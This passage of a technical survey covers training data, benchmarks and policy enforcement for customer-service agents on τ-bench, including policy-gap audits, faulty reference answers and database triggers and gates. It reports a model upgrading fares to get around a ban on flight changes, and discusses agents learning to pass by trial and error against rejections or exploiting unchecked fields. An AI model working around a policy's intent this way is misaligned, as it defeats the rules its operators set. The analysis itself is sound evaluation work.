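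GEM leads in retail at both model sizes, even though two of the other methods trained their models with the same store's rules. In the airline domain, Simia is far ahead for the smaller model, but for the larger one the gaps between Simia, APIGen-MT and GEM are too small to mean much. With 50 airline tasks and four attempts at each, a score near 36% has a standard error of about 3.4 points, even if every attempt is independent.

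The GEM team describes its data as strictly out-of-domain, but the prompt that generates the conversations includes sample rules for a retail agent. These rules closely resemble τ-bench's retail policy; for example, an order can be cancelled only while it is pending. They may have helped GEM in retail, the domain where it leads, although one example in a prompt is much less than a dataset built around that domain.

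The comparison holds the model and the simulated customer constant, but the datasets differ in size and in the ability of the models that wrote them. It used 10,000 GEM conversations, 50,000 each from TOUCAN and Simia, and the much smaller APIGen-MT set. These differences could explain why training on TOUCAN or MUA made the 8-billion-parameter model worse at retail than before. TOUCAN reports a similar problem within its own data. Training a 14-billion-parameter model on single-turn examples alone cut its τ-bench retail score from 44.5% to 37.0%, while training on the full mixture raised it to 48.5%.

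### Why scores from different papers don't line up

Most papers compare their results with figures copied from other papers. The retail scores on τ²-bench show how little such a comparison can tell.

| Training data | Model | Who plays the customer | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOUCAN | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-4o | 49.1% | 52.6% | 3.5 |
| GEM | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1 | 43.2% | 55.5% | 12.3 |
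| ASTRA (with reinforcement learning) | Qwen3-32B | GPT-5.1 | 64.7% | 75.2% | 10.5 |
| LOGIGEN (imitation only) | Qwen3-32B | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53.3% | 82.0% | 28.7 |

Before any training, the same Qwen3 model scored between 43.2% and 64.7%. The untrained model in *ASTRA* scored nine points higher than the GEM-trained model, but that gap is not evidence about the value of GEM's data.

The simulated customer cannot be the only cause of these differences, because scores also vary on BFCL's multi-turn cases, which have no simulated customer. Qwen3-32B scores 28.4% on them in the GEM paper, 43.1% in the TOUCAN paper and 49.6% in the ASTRA paper. Differences in prompt format, sampling settings and whether the model reasons before answering probably all contribute. The measured effect of a single dataset can vary too. Xu and colleagues report that TOUCAN raised a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's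 score on these cases from 19.8% to 35.3%, but in the study of single-call tasks, where TOUCAN was the public collection, it raised the same model's score only from 15.6% to 18.3%. The two teams may have used different selections from the data.

Zeng and colleagues compare LOGIGEN's scores with those of GEM, TOUCAN and others, and conclude that their training signal is "fundamentally superior" to ungrounded reverse synthesis. In retail, LOGIGEN's imitation-trained model scores 26.5 points higher than GEM's, but 10.1 points of that gap existed before training. LOGIGEN's gain from training is still more than twice GEM's. However, LOGIGEN also had twice as many trajectories and a different teacher model, and the same model played the customer in its training data and in the test. The advantage may well be real, but these figures cannot show how much of it comes from the way the tasks were made.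 Measuring that would require a test with the same starting model, teacher, simulated customer and number of trajectories for each method.

### A checklist for any dataset

Before using a dataset to train an agent on business policies, a developer can ask four questions:

1. Is there an explicit policy? The rules should be in the agent's instructions, in enough detail for a reader to decide whether a given request is allowed. A list of function descriptions is not a policy.
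2. Can the environment run again? The developer should be able to reset the database, make a call that appears in no recorded trajectory and get a consistent result.
3. What share of requests must the agent refuse under the rules? Requests with no suitable tool belong in a separate count. The set also needs similar requests that the rules allow, or the agent could do well by refusing everyone.
4. Is there a state check that a program can run on new attempts as well as on the recorded ones?

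| Dataset | Explicit policy | Environment that can run again | Requests that the rules forbid | State check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolACE | no | no | not a separate category; some requests need no tool | no |
| TOUCAN | no | only live servers that others control | not a separate category; a third of the training mix lacks a suitable tool | no |
| APIGen-MT | yes, from τ-bench | yes, from τ-bench, but the release consists of trajectories | probably few | yes, when making the data |
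| GEM | yes, short rules from each text | no | yes, in unknown proportion | no |
| ASTRA (reinforcement learning) | no | yes | no policy to forbid them | no, it checks answers |

A developer who only needs a model to choose tools and write correct calls doesn't need most of this, and TOUCAN offers by far the most examples. Its results are mixed, so a small trial run is advisable. For reinforcement learning on business policies, none of the five is enough without changes. The closest option is to rebuild APIGen-MT's blueprints on τ-bench's public environment, add requests that the agent must refuse, and test the agent in other domains.

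## Writing the business policy and finding its gaps

A developer who builds task packages has to settle the business policy first, because every target state depends on it. If the policy allows two defensible actions in the same situation, two different final databases are correct. A state check that accepts only one of them will fail some agents that followed the rules.

The flight change has this problem in τ-bench's airline domain, where the cheapest fare is basic economy. One rule is "Basic economy flights cannot be modified," and another is "All reservations, including basic economy, can change cabin without changing the flights." Suppose a customer with a basic economy ticket wants to fly on Sunday instead of Friday. The agent could refuse, or it could upgrade the ticket to economy and then change the flights. Each call on its own obeys the rules, because the customer holds an economy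 ticket by the time the flights change. But it is unclear from the policy whether the ban on changes still applies after an upgrade. If it does, the final database should match the starting one; otherwise, it should show a new cabin, a new flight and an extra charge.

Capable models find this route by themselves. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (a published report on the model's tests) describes how the model upgraded customers and then changed their flights, or cancelled a booking and made a new one. The benchmark marked these attempts wrong because the expected response was a refusal. When Anthropic added wording to clarify that the policy was meant to prevent any path to a change, the model stopped doing this.

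### An audit of two policies

Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, searched τ²-bench's airline and retail policies for such gaps. The audit began with the text alone, before any look at what agents had done. Cao put four questions to each clause:

- Scope: does the clause cover this situation at all?
- Boundary: does it cover edge cases, such as a change that costs nothing or a customer who declines an offer?
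- Composition: if several clauses apply, is it clear how they combine?
- Assumption: does the clause rely on something that the policy never states?

Cao treated a clause that failed any of these tests as a candidate gap, then examined the trajectories of GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3, each of which had attempted the 50 airline and 114 retail tasks four times. Cao counted a failed task as affected by a gap if the agent had relied on a particular clause, the clause was actually unclear, and a competent human employee could have defended the same decision. If the target answer was wrong under every reading of the policy, Cao classed the task as an annotation conflict, which requires correcting the answer rather than adding a rule.

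The audit found 17 gaps, 15 in the airline policy and two in the retail policy. Cao sorts gaps into five kinds:

| Kind of gap | What is wrong | Example | Number found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope gap | No rule covers the situation | May an agent cancel and rebook to get around a ban on changes? | 4 |
| Silent on an edge case | A rule covers the topic but not a boundary case | Can a customer who keeps a delayed flight get compensation? | 6 |
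| Implicit precondition | A rule depends on something undefined | When do the "last 24 hours" for free cancellation start? | 4 |
| Compositional ambiguity | Each rule is clear, but not whether they can apply in sequence | May an agent upgrade the cabin and then change the flight? | 3 |
| Conflicting clauses | Two clear rules give contradictory instructions | The one candidate, about travel insurance, was an annotation conflict | 0 |

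Only five of the 17 gaps affected existing tasks (seven airline tasks and no retail tasks). The other 12 could matter when developers of training data write new tasks under the same rules.

### How far the gaps explain the scores

The three models succeeded in 37% of attempts at the seven affected tasks and 51% of attempts at the other 43 airline tasks. GPT-5 had by far the largest difference, 32% against 65%, while Kimi and Mistral each scored about five points lower on the affected tasks. Results also varied more from one attempt to the next. The average variance between a model's four attempts at a task was 0.110 on affected tasks and 0.068 on the others, a ratio of 1.62. (It is 0 when all four attempts agree and 0.25 when they split evenly.)

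Cao argues that if the affected tasks were simply harder, the strongest model should have suffered least. That is reasonable, but seven tasks is a small sample, and the comparison is not entirely fair because the trace check only considered tasks with at least one failed attempt, which by itself lowers the affected group's average. Also, seven of Kimi's 16 failures on these tasks were unrelated to the policy, since those runs broke down after tool errors or missing data.

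Individual attempts are more convincing than the averages. In one task, a customer complains about a delayed flight but doesn't want to change it. The policy lets the agent offer a certificate "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". The target included a $150 certificate but left the booking unchanged. In one attempt, GPT-5 concluded that it had to change the flights first, did so, and then issued a $150 certificate. The attempt failed because of the flight change. All 12 attempts at this task failed.

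### Why the airline and not the shop

According to Cao, a gap affects scores when the rules are complex and the tools don't check them. The retail rules mostly depend on whether an order is pending or delivered, which a tool can check. One of the two retail gaps concerns whether a customer can cancel or return an order after the agent has modified it. The agent never decides this, because modifying an order changes its status and the tools then reject further changes. An airline reservation keeps its status after a change, so an agent can upgrade it and then change it again. The airline policy also states that the tools do not check whether a customer qualifies for a cancellation or compensation.

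| | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Clauses with an "if" | 24 | 13 |
| Rules with alternative ways to qualify | 2 | 0 |
| Checks built into the tools | 18 | 32 |
| Statuses that block further action | 1 | 4 |
| Gaps in the policy | 15 | 2 |
| Tasks affected | 7 | 0 |

Comparing two domains cannot confirm this explanation, as Cao acknowledges, because the airline domain has both the more complex rules and the weaker checks, and either could be responsible on its own. A better test would keep the airline policy unchanged, add checks to the tools, and measure whether agents became more consistent. Another would remove checks from the retail tools.

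### Correcting tasks without correcting the rule

τ³-bench changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven that Cao identified. Barres and colleagues credit many of the corrections to an audit by Amazon and to contributions from others, including Anthropic. But when Cao compared the files, the airline and retail policies were identical to the old ones, down to the last byte.

Two tasks involve the upgrade route. In one, a customer, Ivan Rossi, wants to swap a basic economy itinerary for a nonstop flight, and the target is to upgrade him and then change the flight. In the other, a customer with a family emergency wants to move a basic economy flight, and the target is to refuse the change. The maintainers kept both targets and rewrote the customers' instructions. Rossi now asks for an upgrade followed by a separate flight change, and the other customer refuses to upgrade under any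 circumstances.

Cao describes these as opposite answers under the same clause, but they don't strictly contradict each other, because even if an upgrade does lift the ban, the agent can't use it for a customer who refuses to upgrade. The policy still doesn't settle whether the agent may suggest the upgrade, and the question will come up again with any new customer who neither requests nor refuses one. Cao adds one sentence to the policy, saying that the agent must not propose an upgrade as a way around a restriction unless the customer explicitly asks for it. This produces the right answer for both customers and for later ones.

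The Amazon audit appears in *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly about a safeguard for agents. The team reviewed every airline and retail task by hand and estimated that faults had limited scores to about 70% in the airline domain and 92% in retail. Some retail targets were wrong, even though Cao found no retail task affected by a policy gap. One target exchanged an item for the identical item, although the policy requires a different option. Many of the instructions given to customers also lacked necessary details. One told the customer to pay with "the credit card" when the account had two.

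Correcting the airline tasks moved GPT-5 from last place to first among the models that Cuadron and colleagues tested. Its score rose from 45.3% to 78.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 51.3% to 72.1% and Qwen3-Thinking from 49.3% to 58.5%. Anthropic's own corrections also widened the gap between two models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both scored about 70% on the original tasks, but 87.8% and 77.4% on the corrected ones.

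Cuadron and colleagues listed several acceptable sequences of calls for five airline tasks, and some of these sequences lead to different final states. One customer's new booking may include either no checked bags or three free ones. For another customer, Rossi, the agent may upgrade and change the flight in two calls or in one. Each of Cao's three models tried the single call once, and all three attempts scored zero under the original target.

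### Wrong answers under clear rules

Reference answers can be wrong even when the policy is clear. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) audited nine other benchmarks that require a model to apply written rules. In RuleArena's tax tasks, the form has an instruction to enter zero if a certain subtotal is negative. The program that calculated the reference answers skipped this step, and correcting it changed 27 of the 300 answers. With the models' responses unchanged, accepted answers rose from 209 to 224 for one model, 241 to 261 for another and 195 to 220 for a third.

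Faults in a scoring program can do even more damage. In a set of tax questions from LegalBench, the scorer deleted decimal points, so it read $259,487.13 as 25,948,713. It also rejected every correct answer of zero. Fixing both faults raised the number of accepted answers from 8 or 9 out of 96 to between 87 and 91, depending on the model.

Running the answer program again doesn't expose such mistakes. In a benchmark on protecting property from creditors, Xiao and Cai reproduced every published valuation they checked, including amounts that contradicted the benchmark's later answers. τ-bench's method of replaying actions to produce target states has the same limitation, because the replay shows the result of the chosen actions without checking whether the policy allows them.

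Xiao and Cai distinguish correcting an answer from changing the task. If the rules and the case stay the same, a developer can correct the answer and rescore old responses. If the rules change, the developer has to run the models again. For example, the rules in RuleArena's airline tasks don't specify which of a passenger's bags should get the free allowances, and in one case the total is $1,019 or $949 depending on the choice. Telling the model to find the lowest total would remove the ambiguity, but it would also create a new task.

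Some rules leave a choice open on purpose. In a fraud procedure from SOP-Bench, a set of tasks based on company procedures, the default for a medium-risk case is suspension, but an investigator may issue a warning instead. Of the 200 recorded answers, 39 are warnings in medium-risk cases. An agent that chose suspension in those cases would follow the policy but fail to match the recorded answers.

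### Learning the rules from failures

An audit depends on someone noticing the gap. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyBank*, tried to clarify rules from an agent's mistakes. They distinguish the written policy from the one that the company actually wants. Let w(s, a) be the verdict of the written rules on action a in state s, either permit or deny, and let r(s, a) be the verdict that the company wants. The gap is then

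{(s, a) : w(s, a) ≠ r(s, a)}

An agent that follows the written rules perfectly will still fail in these cases. The definition works only if the text always gives a single verdict, and the text doesn't give one for the cabin upgrade, so the agent has to guess.

PolicyBank is a memory of clarified rules. After each task, a developer reports whether the agent passed and explains what it should have done. A second model reads the trajectory and this feedback, then adds a rule, revises one or leaves the memory unchanged. Each entry covers one use of one tool, such as cancelling an insured booking, and lists when it applies, what to verify, who is eligible and how to proceed. The agent looks up entries during later tasks, and its weights don't change.

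To test the method, Choi and colleagues took τ-bench tasks that four leading models consistently failed because of the policy. For each one they wrote three new tasks with the same gap: a simpler version, one with a different situation or customer, and a more complicated one. These are Gemini 3 Pro's results on the 21 new airline tasks:

| What the agent had | pass^1 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy only | 1% | 0% |
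| PolicyBank, pass/fail feedback only | 31% | 0% |
| PolicyBank, feedback with explanations | 74% | 48% |
| Clarifications written by people | 90% | 87% |

The explanations accounted for most of the difference, and clear rules from people worked best, especially for reliability. The new tasks came right after the failure they were based on, which makes this kind of learning easy.

A rule learned from one failure can be too broad. In one task, the target allowed an insured customer to cancel for reasons other than health or weather. The rule that the memory then added also permitted a voluntary cancellation that should have been refused. Feedback on that mistake narrowed the rule. A developer who clarifies a policy should therefore test the new wording on requests it should forbid as well as those it should allow.

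More fundamentally, the experiment relies on a disputed reading of the policy. Choi and colleagues treated the benchmark's original targets as what the company wants, so their agent learned to compensate customers who keep a delayed flight. Cuadron and colleagues and the τ³-bench maintainers read the clause on delayed flights the opposite way and removed the compensation certificates. PolicyBank can teach an agent an unwritten preference whether or not that preference is right.

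### What faulty targets do in training

None of these teams measured how training on faulty targets affects an agent, so the effect described here is inferred from how GRPO works. A target that no rollout reaches, as in the task with the $150 certificate, gives no training signal, so it wastes compute but doesn't teach the model anything false.

Targets that the model sometimes reaches are more harmful. GPT-5 succeeded in one of four attempts at the Rossi task. If those attempts had been a training group, the success would have had an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. The success used two calls, and one of the failures made the same upgrade and flight change in a single call. In the task with the family emergency, GPT-5 scored zero for an attempt that used the upgrade route. Training on both tasks would reward the route in one and penalize it in the other, with no rule to explain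 the difference. The model might learn to rely on an irrelevant detail, such as whether the customer mentions an emergency.

Filtering tasks by difficulty could make this worse. On the seven affected tasks, 11 of the 21 model-task combinations (52%) had mixed outcomes in four attempts. Cao's variance figure implies a share of only 27% to 36% on the other airline tasks. A developer who keeps tasks that the model sometimes solves would therefore tend to keep the ambiguous ones. In supervised fine-tuning, keeping only trajectories that pass the state check has a similar effect, because it discards those that followed a different reading of the rules.

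A preference that is the same in every task does less harm, because the model learns a convention that the developer could have written down. That convention becomes a problem when the agent works for a company with a different one.

### A procedure for writing the policy

The evidence supports working in this order:

1. Audit every clause with Cao's four tests before creating any tasks. Pay particular attention to pairs of actions that the rules allow separately, such as an upgrade followed by a change or a cancellation followed by a new booking.
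2. Decide what each unclear rule should mean and write the decision into the policy. For a real company, someone with authority over the rule has to decide. For an invented company the developer can simply choose. This should happen before anyone turns the rules into code, because the code will enforce whichever reading the programmer had in mind.
3. Run several different models on a sample of tasks and read the trajectories where they disagree or where one model's results vary. For each failure, check whether the agent made a mistake, the target is wrong or the rule is unclear.
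4. If the rule is unclear, clarify it in the policy and not just in one customer's instructions. Then recheck every task that the rule affects and replace old trajectories that no longer comply. Princeton HAL dropped 24 faulty airline tasks instead, which is quick and reasonable for a test, but new training tasks would run into the same unclear clauses.
5. If the company wants to leave a choice open, state this in the policy and let the state check accept any of the permitted final states. Each of them needs its own check against the rules, because an overly generous list would reward violations.

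## Building an environment that enforces the policy

Once the business policy is clear, the developer needs software that carries out the agent's calls and keeps the records. The developer must also decide what happens when the agent attempts something the policy forbids. Suppose the policy forbids changes to the cheapest fare, and the agent calls the rebooking function for a customer who has one. If the function rewrites the booking, the agent gets the same response as for an allowed change, and only a later check can reveal the mistake. If the software rejects the call, the booking stays as it was and the agent finds out immediately.

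A compiled policy is a set of business rules that a developer has written as code or database constraints to reject forbidden changes. The rules can go in a tool's code, the database or a separate gate. A fourth option is to skip compiled rules and have a language model imitate the whole backend.

| Where the rules sit | What the developer can count on | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|
| In the prompt of a language model that imitates the backend | A plausible reply to any call | Replies contradict one another or ignore a rule |
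| In the code of each tool | Consistent records, and a check whenever the agent uses that tool | A missing check lets a forbidden change through |
| In the database | A check on every write of the kind it covers, whichever tool makes it | The check covers too few kinds of write or reads a wrong value |
| In a gate between the agent and the tools | A check before the tool runs, which can also use the conversation | A missing rule lets violations through, and an overly broad one blocks legitimate work |

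### A language model in place of the backend

The quickest option is to have a language model simulate the backend instead of building one. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) describes Simia, the source of one of the datasets in the GEM comparison. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI's o4-mini receives the tool descriptions, the expected result format, one sample trajectory and the conversation so far, and makes up the result of each call. At the end, it also judges whether the agent succeeded and assigns a reward of 1 or 0.

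In one example, the agent looks up an airline customer whose profile does not appear in the sample trajectory. The model simulating the tool results invents a suitable record, with an email address, a New York street address, a date of birth, a credit card and a booking number. An agent can practise reading this record, but it exists only in the text of the conversation. Twenty calls later, the model might give a different card number, or overlook a rule and accept a forbidden flight change. There is also no database state to check, so the reward depends on the same model's judgement.

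Simia works better as a source of transcripts. Li and colleagues expanded APIGen-MT's 5,000 trajectories into 90,000 simulated ones. Training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to imitate these raised its average score on τ²-bench's airline and retail tasks from 23.8% to 49.3%, while imitating the original 5,000 raised it only to 35.7%. Reinforcement learning with the simulated backend then added 1.7 points. It helped more on office tasks, raising another model's score from 42.6% to 49.6%. These runs lasted only 64 steps, so they are weak evidence of what longer training would achieve.

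### Checks inside the tools

Other teams have language models write a working program. In *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling*, Fang, Cai and colleagues (2025) present Alibaba's AgentScaler. They collected more than 30,000 functions and grouped those with similar parameters into more than 1,000 domains. For each domain, a model designs a database and writes every tool as Python code that reads or changes it. The code generated this way for τ-bench's domains closely resembled the benchmark's own.

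Because the tools run real code on a database, the agent's changes to a booking persist. But AgentScaler builds its environments without a step for writing or enforcing a business policy. A generated rebooking tool might reject a booking number that does not exist, but nothing would require it to check the fare. Fang and colleagues keep trajectories in which a tool returned an error if the agent still reached the right result, so a model can learn to recover from errors.

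*EnvScaler* includes rules from the start. A language model reads an existing task, works out what kind of system the task belongs to, and plans the system's data, rules and tools. The rules go into the agent's documentation, and the model also receives them when it writes each tool. The environments average 4.6 rules and 18.6 tools. By comparison, Cao counted 24 clauses with an "if" in τ-bench's airline policy, although a clause and a rule are not quite the same unit.

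To test an environment, one agent sends it 100 calls, some of them deliberately invalid, such as deleting a file that doesn't exist. For each call, a second agent reads the tool's code, its result and the change in the database, and judges whether the tool behaved as expected. The pipeline keeps an environment for training if at least 85% of the calls pass. Each environment costs about $1 to build, and testing accounts for three-quarters of that.

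*EnvFactory* requires more of its 85 environments. Its test agent checks that the tools match their descriptions, run without crashing, return the expected results and change the database correctly. When a test fails, the agent reports where the fault is, and a coding agent revises the program until all tests pass or it reaches the revision limit. *ToolSpace* (2026), a later paper on combining tools across environments, lists repair from execution feedback among the newer developments in this area. But a rebooking tool that changes a ticket on the cheapest fare would pass all four of EnvFactory's tests even if the airline's policy forbids the change, because none of them compares the tool with a business policy.

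The training results are consistent with this limitation. *EnvScaler* raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score by 13.0 points on BFCL's multi-turn cases and by 12.5 on ACEBench's agent tasks, but by only 6.6 on τ-bench. *EnvScaler* attributes the smaller gain to τ-bench's demand for deep reasoning under complex rules. The short rule lists in its environments may also have contributed, but the paper did not test this.

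### LOGIGEN's Architect

Zeng and colleagues consider checks in tool code brittle, because one omitted check is enough to let a forbidden change through. LOGIGEN puts the rules in the database instead, mainly as triggers. A trigger is code that the database runs automatically before or after someone adds or changes a row. A "before" trigger can cancel the write.

A language-model agent called the Architect builds the environment from a few lines about a business, in four stages:

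1. Plan. The Architect drafts a blueprint with branching conditions, permissions that depend on a person's role, and steps that nobody can undo. This keeps the environment from becoming a simple record-keeping system.
2. Policy text. It expands the original lines into a full business policy, with rules, permissions, procedures and the data that they require.
3. Tables. It designs the database, including the links between tables and the values that each column accepts.
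4. Triggers. It turns the operating rules into code. "Before" triggers reject forbidden writes, and "after" triggers do the bookkeeping, such as reducing the stock after a sale.

After each stage, a verifier agent compares the new part with the one it came from, using a checklist drawn from the policy. It also runs the database code to confirm that the tables and triggers compile. If it finds a problem, it writes an error report and the Architect tries again. The triggers take an average of 10.0 turns, compared with 7.1 for the tables and 2.7 for the policy. The Architect succeeds 68.5% of the time, at an average cost of 1.22 yuan, and has produced more than 2,000 environments.

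The trained agent gets basic tools that query, insert or update rows in one table at a time. It has no tool for deleting rows, so a cancelled booking stays in the database with a new status. The tool descriptions list the conditions the triggers enforce and the changes they make automatically. When a trigger rejects a call, the agent receives a structured message with an error code, an explanation, the rule the call broke and a hint.

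### One flight booking, step by step

The published example, a portal where employees book business trips, starts from five rules. Flights over $1,000 need a manager's approval, only directors and above may fly business class, and every trip needs a stated purpose. Hotels must be on a preferred list to be fully reimbursed. The system counts time in steps instead of dates, and a booking made fewer than three steps before departure gets a policy-violation flag. The Architect turned these rules into a long policy, nine tables, and 15 triggers.

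Suppose an ordinary employee wants an economy flight for $1,200, and the company's limit for flights without approval is $1,000. The booking takes place at step 10 and the flight leaves at step 15. When the agent inserts the booking, one trigger reads the number of flights already on the trip and rejects the booking if there are three. Another confirms that the trip is open for bookings and that the employee may use the chosen cabin. It then works out whether the flight needs approval:

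approval needed = (cost > limit) and not (waiver A) and not (waiver B)

Waiver A applies if the traveller is a director or vice-president and the flight costs less than $500. Waiver B applies if the flight departs fewer than 3 steps after it is booked. Neither applies here. If the agent has marked approval as "not required", the trigger rejects the booking with an instruction to mark approval as "pending". Once the agent does so, the database accepts the booking and another trigger creates an approval request. When a manager approves the request, another trigger issues the ticket.

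| Traveller | Cost | Limit | Steps before departure | Approval needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | $1,200 | $1,000 | 5 | yes |
| Employee | $1,200 | $1,000 | 2 | no, because of waiver B |
| Director | $450 | $1,000 | 5 | no, because it is under the limit |
| Director | $450 | $300 | 5 | no, because of waiver A |

Waiver A makes a difference only if the company sets a director's limit below $500. At the original $1,000 limit, any flight cheap enough to qualify for the waiver is already exempt.

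Waiver B nearly reverses one of the original rules. A late booking still gets a policy-violation flag, but it now also skips the manager's approval, so an employee could avoid needing approval for a $1,200 flight by booking it at the last minute. The verification chain that Zeng and colleagues describe runs from the policy to the tables to the triggers, so it can confirm that the triggers match the policy without revealing that the policy has drifted from the original rules. This drift does little harm for an invented company, because the agent is trained and tested on the expanded policy. A real company would have to compare the expanded policy with its own rules.

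The policy also has a gap of the kind Cao looked for. It contains no procedure for issuing a ticket when a flight needs no approval, and no trigger issues one automatically. An agent could either leave the booking pending or mark it as ticketed, and the final state would differ.

### What a trigger can and cannot check

A trigger has access only to the write it intercepts and the rows already in the database, but many of the travel policy's clauses concern the conversation.

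| Clause in the travel policy | Can a trigger enforce it? |
|---|---|
| Only directors and vice-presidents may fly business class | Yes, because the database holds the traveller's rank and the cabin |
| Expensive flights need approval | Yes, from the cost, the limit, the rank and the two steps |
| A flight cancelled more than two steps after booking earns half its price back | Yes, by recalculating the refund |
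| Nobody may approve their own trip | Yes, by comparing the approver with the traveller |
| Verify the user's identity first | No, because the verification leaves no row |
| Summarize each change and obtain a "yes" | No, because the database holds no record of the conversation |
| Make one tool call at a time | No, although the program that runs the tools could enforce it |
| Do not invent vendors or rules | Only in part: a trigger can reject an unknown hotel vendor, but not a false statement to the user |

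If a developer added a column for the agent to record that the user said "yes", a trigger could check only what the agent entered, not whether the user had said it.

Even the enforceable clauses depend on what the agent enters. No table lists the available flights and their prices, so the triggers can't check the cost the agent gives. The agent also supplies the step of each booking or cancellation, and if it gives a booking step close to departure, the flight becomes exempt from approval.

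### Faults in the published triggers

Under the policy, a trip can have at most three active flights, and the system raises the trip's flight count after each new booking. The trigger that enforces the limit reads this count, but no trigger raises it when the agent inserts a booking. The database recalculates the count only when an existing booking changes status, for example when someone cancels it.

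On a new trip, the count therefore stays at zero after each of the first three bookings, so the trigger lets the agent add a fourth. The hotel limit of two has the same fault.

The error can surface later in a confusing way. Suppose a trip has four pending flights and a manager approves one. The approval changes that flight's status to "ticketed", so the database recounts the flights and tries to store 4. The column has a maximum of 3, so the whole approval fails. With five pending flights, the agent cannot cancel even one, because the recount would again give 4.

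Several other rules apply only at the moment of booking:

- An agent can book an economy seat for an ordinary employee and then change the cabin to business while the booking is pending.
- It can book a flight at $900, which needs no approval, and then raise the cost to $1,200.
- It can mark a flight as ticketed while the manager's decision is still pending.
- It can approve a request without naming an approver. The checks on the approver's rank and identity run only if that field has a value.

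These findings come from tracing the published code by hand, not from running it. The example lists the tools only by name, so the tools' code could contain further checks, although Zeng and colleagues describe them as basic data tools. One example can't show how common such faults are among 2,000 environments.

Still, the example weakens the claim that compiling rules into triggers guarantees that they hold for every write. A missing trigger has the same effect as a missing check in a tool. Triggers have an advantage when several tools can write to the same table, because one trigger covers them all. LOGIGEN gives each table only one tool for inserting rows and one for updating them, so it gains little from this.

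The faults matter for training because the target state comes from running calls in the same environment. If the agent that creates the task books a fourth flight, the target state contains that flight, and a trained agent that correctly refuses the booking is marked as failing.

Both faults are easy to fix. The flight-limit trigger could count the active bookings instead of reading a stored number, and the cabin and approval checks could run on updates as well as insertions. A checklist or a successful compilation probably won't expose such faults reliably, so a developer should test every limit with one write that just satisfies it and one that just exceeds it, then try to produce the forbidden result through every tool that can write to the table.

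### A gate between the agent and the tools

A gate inspects each call before it reaches a tool, without changing the environment. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes one built from τ²-bench's written policies. A language model reads the policy and proposes rules, each of which links a condition to one or more tools. A rule blocks its tools either while the condition holds (for example, the reservation is in basic economy) or until it holds (for example, the user has confirmed the change). People write the list of possible conditions in advance, along with the code that tests them.

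The gate uses only facts from tool results and the user's messages, so an agent cannot get past it by claiming that the user agreed. The gate can therefore enforce the confirmation rule, which a trigger cannot do. The agent must get a new confirmation for each attempt at a change. Each check takes a few microseconds and doesn't call a language model.

Many of the proposed rules were unusable. One required the agent to authenticate the user before calling any tool, including the two tools that look up the user for authentication, so no conversation could have made progress. A program compared each rule with the tool descriptions, removed or repaired the defective ones, and merged duplicates. This left 10 airline rules from 79 proposals and 5 retail rules from 53. In a separate test without these checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could never have worked.

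Other rules work as written but don't match the policy. The policy required checking that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the compiler produced a rule that banned payment requests while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying old conversations. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in attempts that had succeeded. Replaying conversations could also help developers find overly strict triggers.

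The replay missed an error in the final airline rules, which block all changes to the flights or cabin of a basic economy booking even though the policy allows cabin changes. The rules would therefore block the upgrade that the revised Rossi task requires.

### Could agents come to rely on rejections?

An agent trained on tools that reject forbidden calls might learn to try a call and see whether it is rejected, but real systems often let forbidden calls through. τ-bench's airline tools, for example, leave the agent to check the rules on flight changes and cancellations, and Yu and colleagues point out that permissive tools carry out forbidden calls without returning an error.

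LOGIGEN's error messages make this habit easy to learn. If the agent enters the wrong refund for a cancelled flight or chooses the wrong approval status, the error message includes the correct one. An agent could therefore complete both tasks by trial and error without applying the rules.

The agent has less reason to rely on rejections because it can plan a valid action in advance from the full policy and the tool descriptions, and because LOGIGEN's reinforcement learning penalizes rejected calls. The results also suggest that the training carries over to more permissive tools. Reinforcement learning raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score from 50.8% to 64.7% on τ²-bench's airline tasks, where the tools allow many violations. The gain in retail, where the tools check more, was larger, from 65.3% to 85.1%. Some reliance on rejections could explain the difference, but so could the faulty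 airline tasks.

A developer could reduce the risk by varying the environment. In some training tasks, it could refuse a forbidden write without giving a hint. In others, the triggers could let the write through, record it where the agent cannot read it, and fail the attempt at the end. The agent would then have to follow the policy without help from the system. None of these teams tested such a mixture.

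### Does a gate make training unnecessary?

If a gate can block forbidden calls at any company, installing one might be easier than training the agent. Yu and colleagues tested their gate with a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, running each of the 50 airline tasks five times and each of the 114 retail tasks four times. They measured violations with a separate, hand-written set of rules.

| Result | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
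|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-changing calls that reached the tools | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Share of those calls that broke a rule | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Task success, pass^1 | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Task success, pass^4 | 21.2% | 34.4% | 24.6% | 22.8% |
| Attempts that succeeded with no violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

The gate greatly reduced violations. Most of its refusals were for changes the user had not confirmed (61% in the airline domain and 84% in retail). The size of the reduction depends partly on how one reads the confirmation rule. If one "yes" may cover several announced changes, the violation rate without the gate drops to 36.8% in the airline domain and 13.6% in retail, and the retail gain in violation-free successes almost disappears.

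Task success improved much less. In the airline domain, the gain in pass^4 was statistically significant, but the gain in pass^1 could be due to chance. Neither retail difference was statistically significant. Even with the gate, the agent failed about half the time in both domains, because the gate can stop a wrong action without supplying the right one.

This is clearer with a second model, Llama 3.3 70B. With the gate, its airline score rose from 22.8% to 46.8%, or 117 successes in 250 attempts. But only 28 state-changing calls reached the tools in all those attempts, so at least 89 of the 117 successes came from tasks the agent could pass without changing the database.

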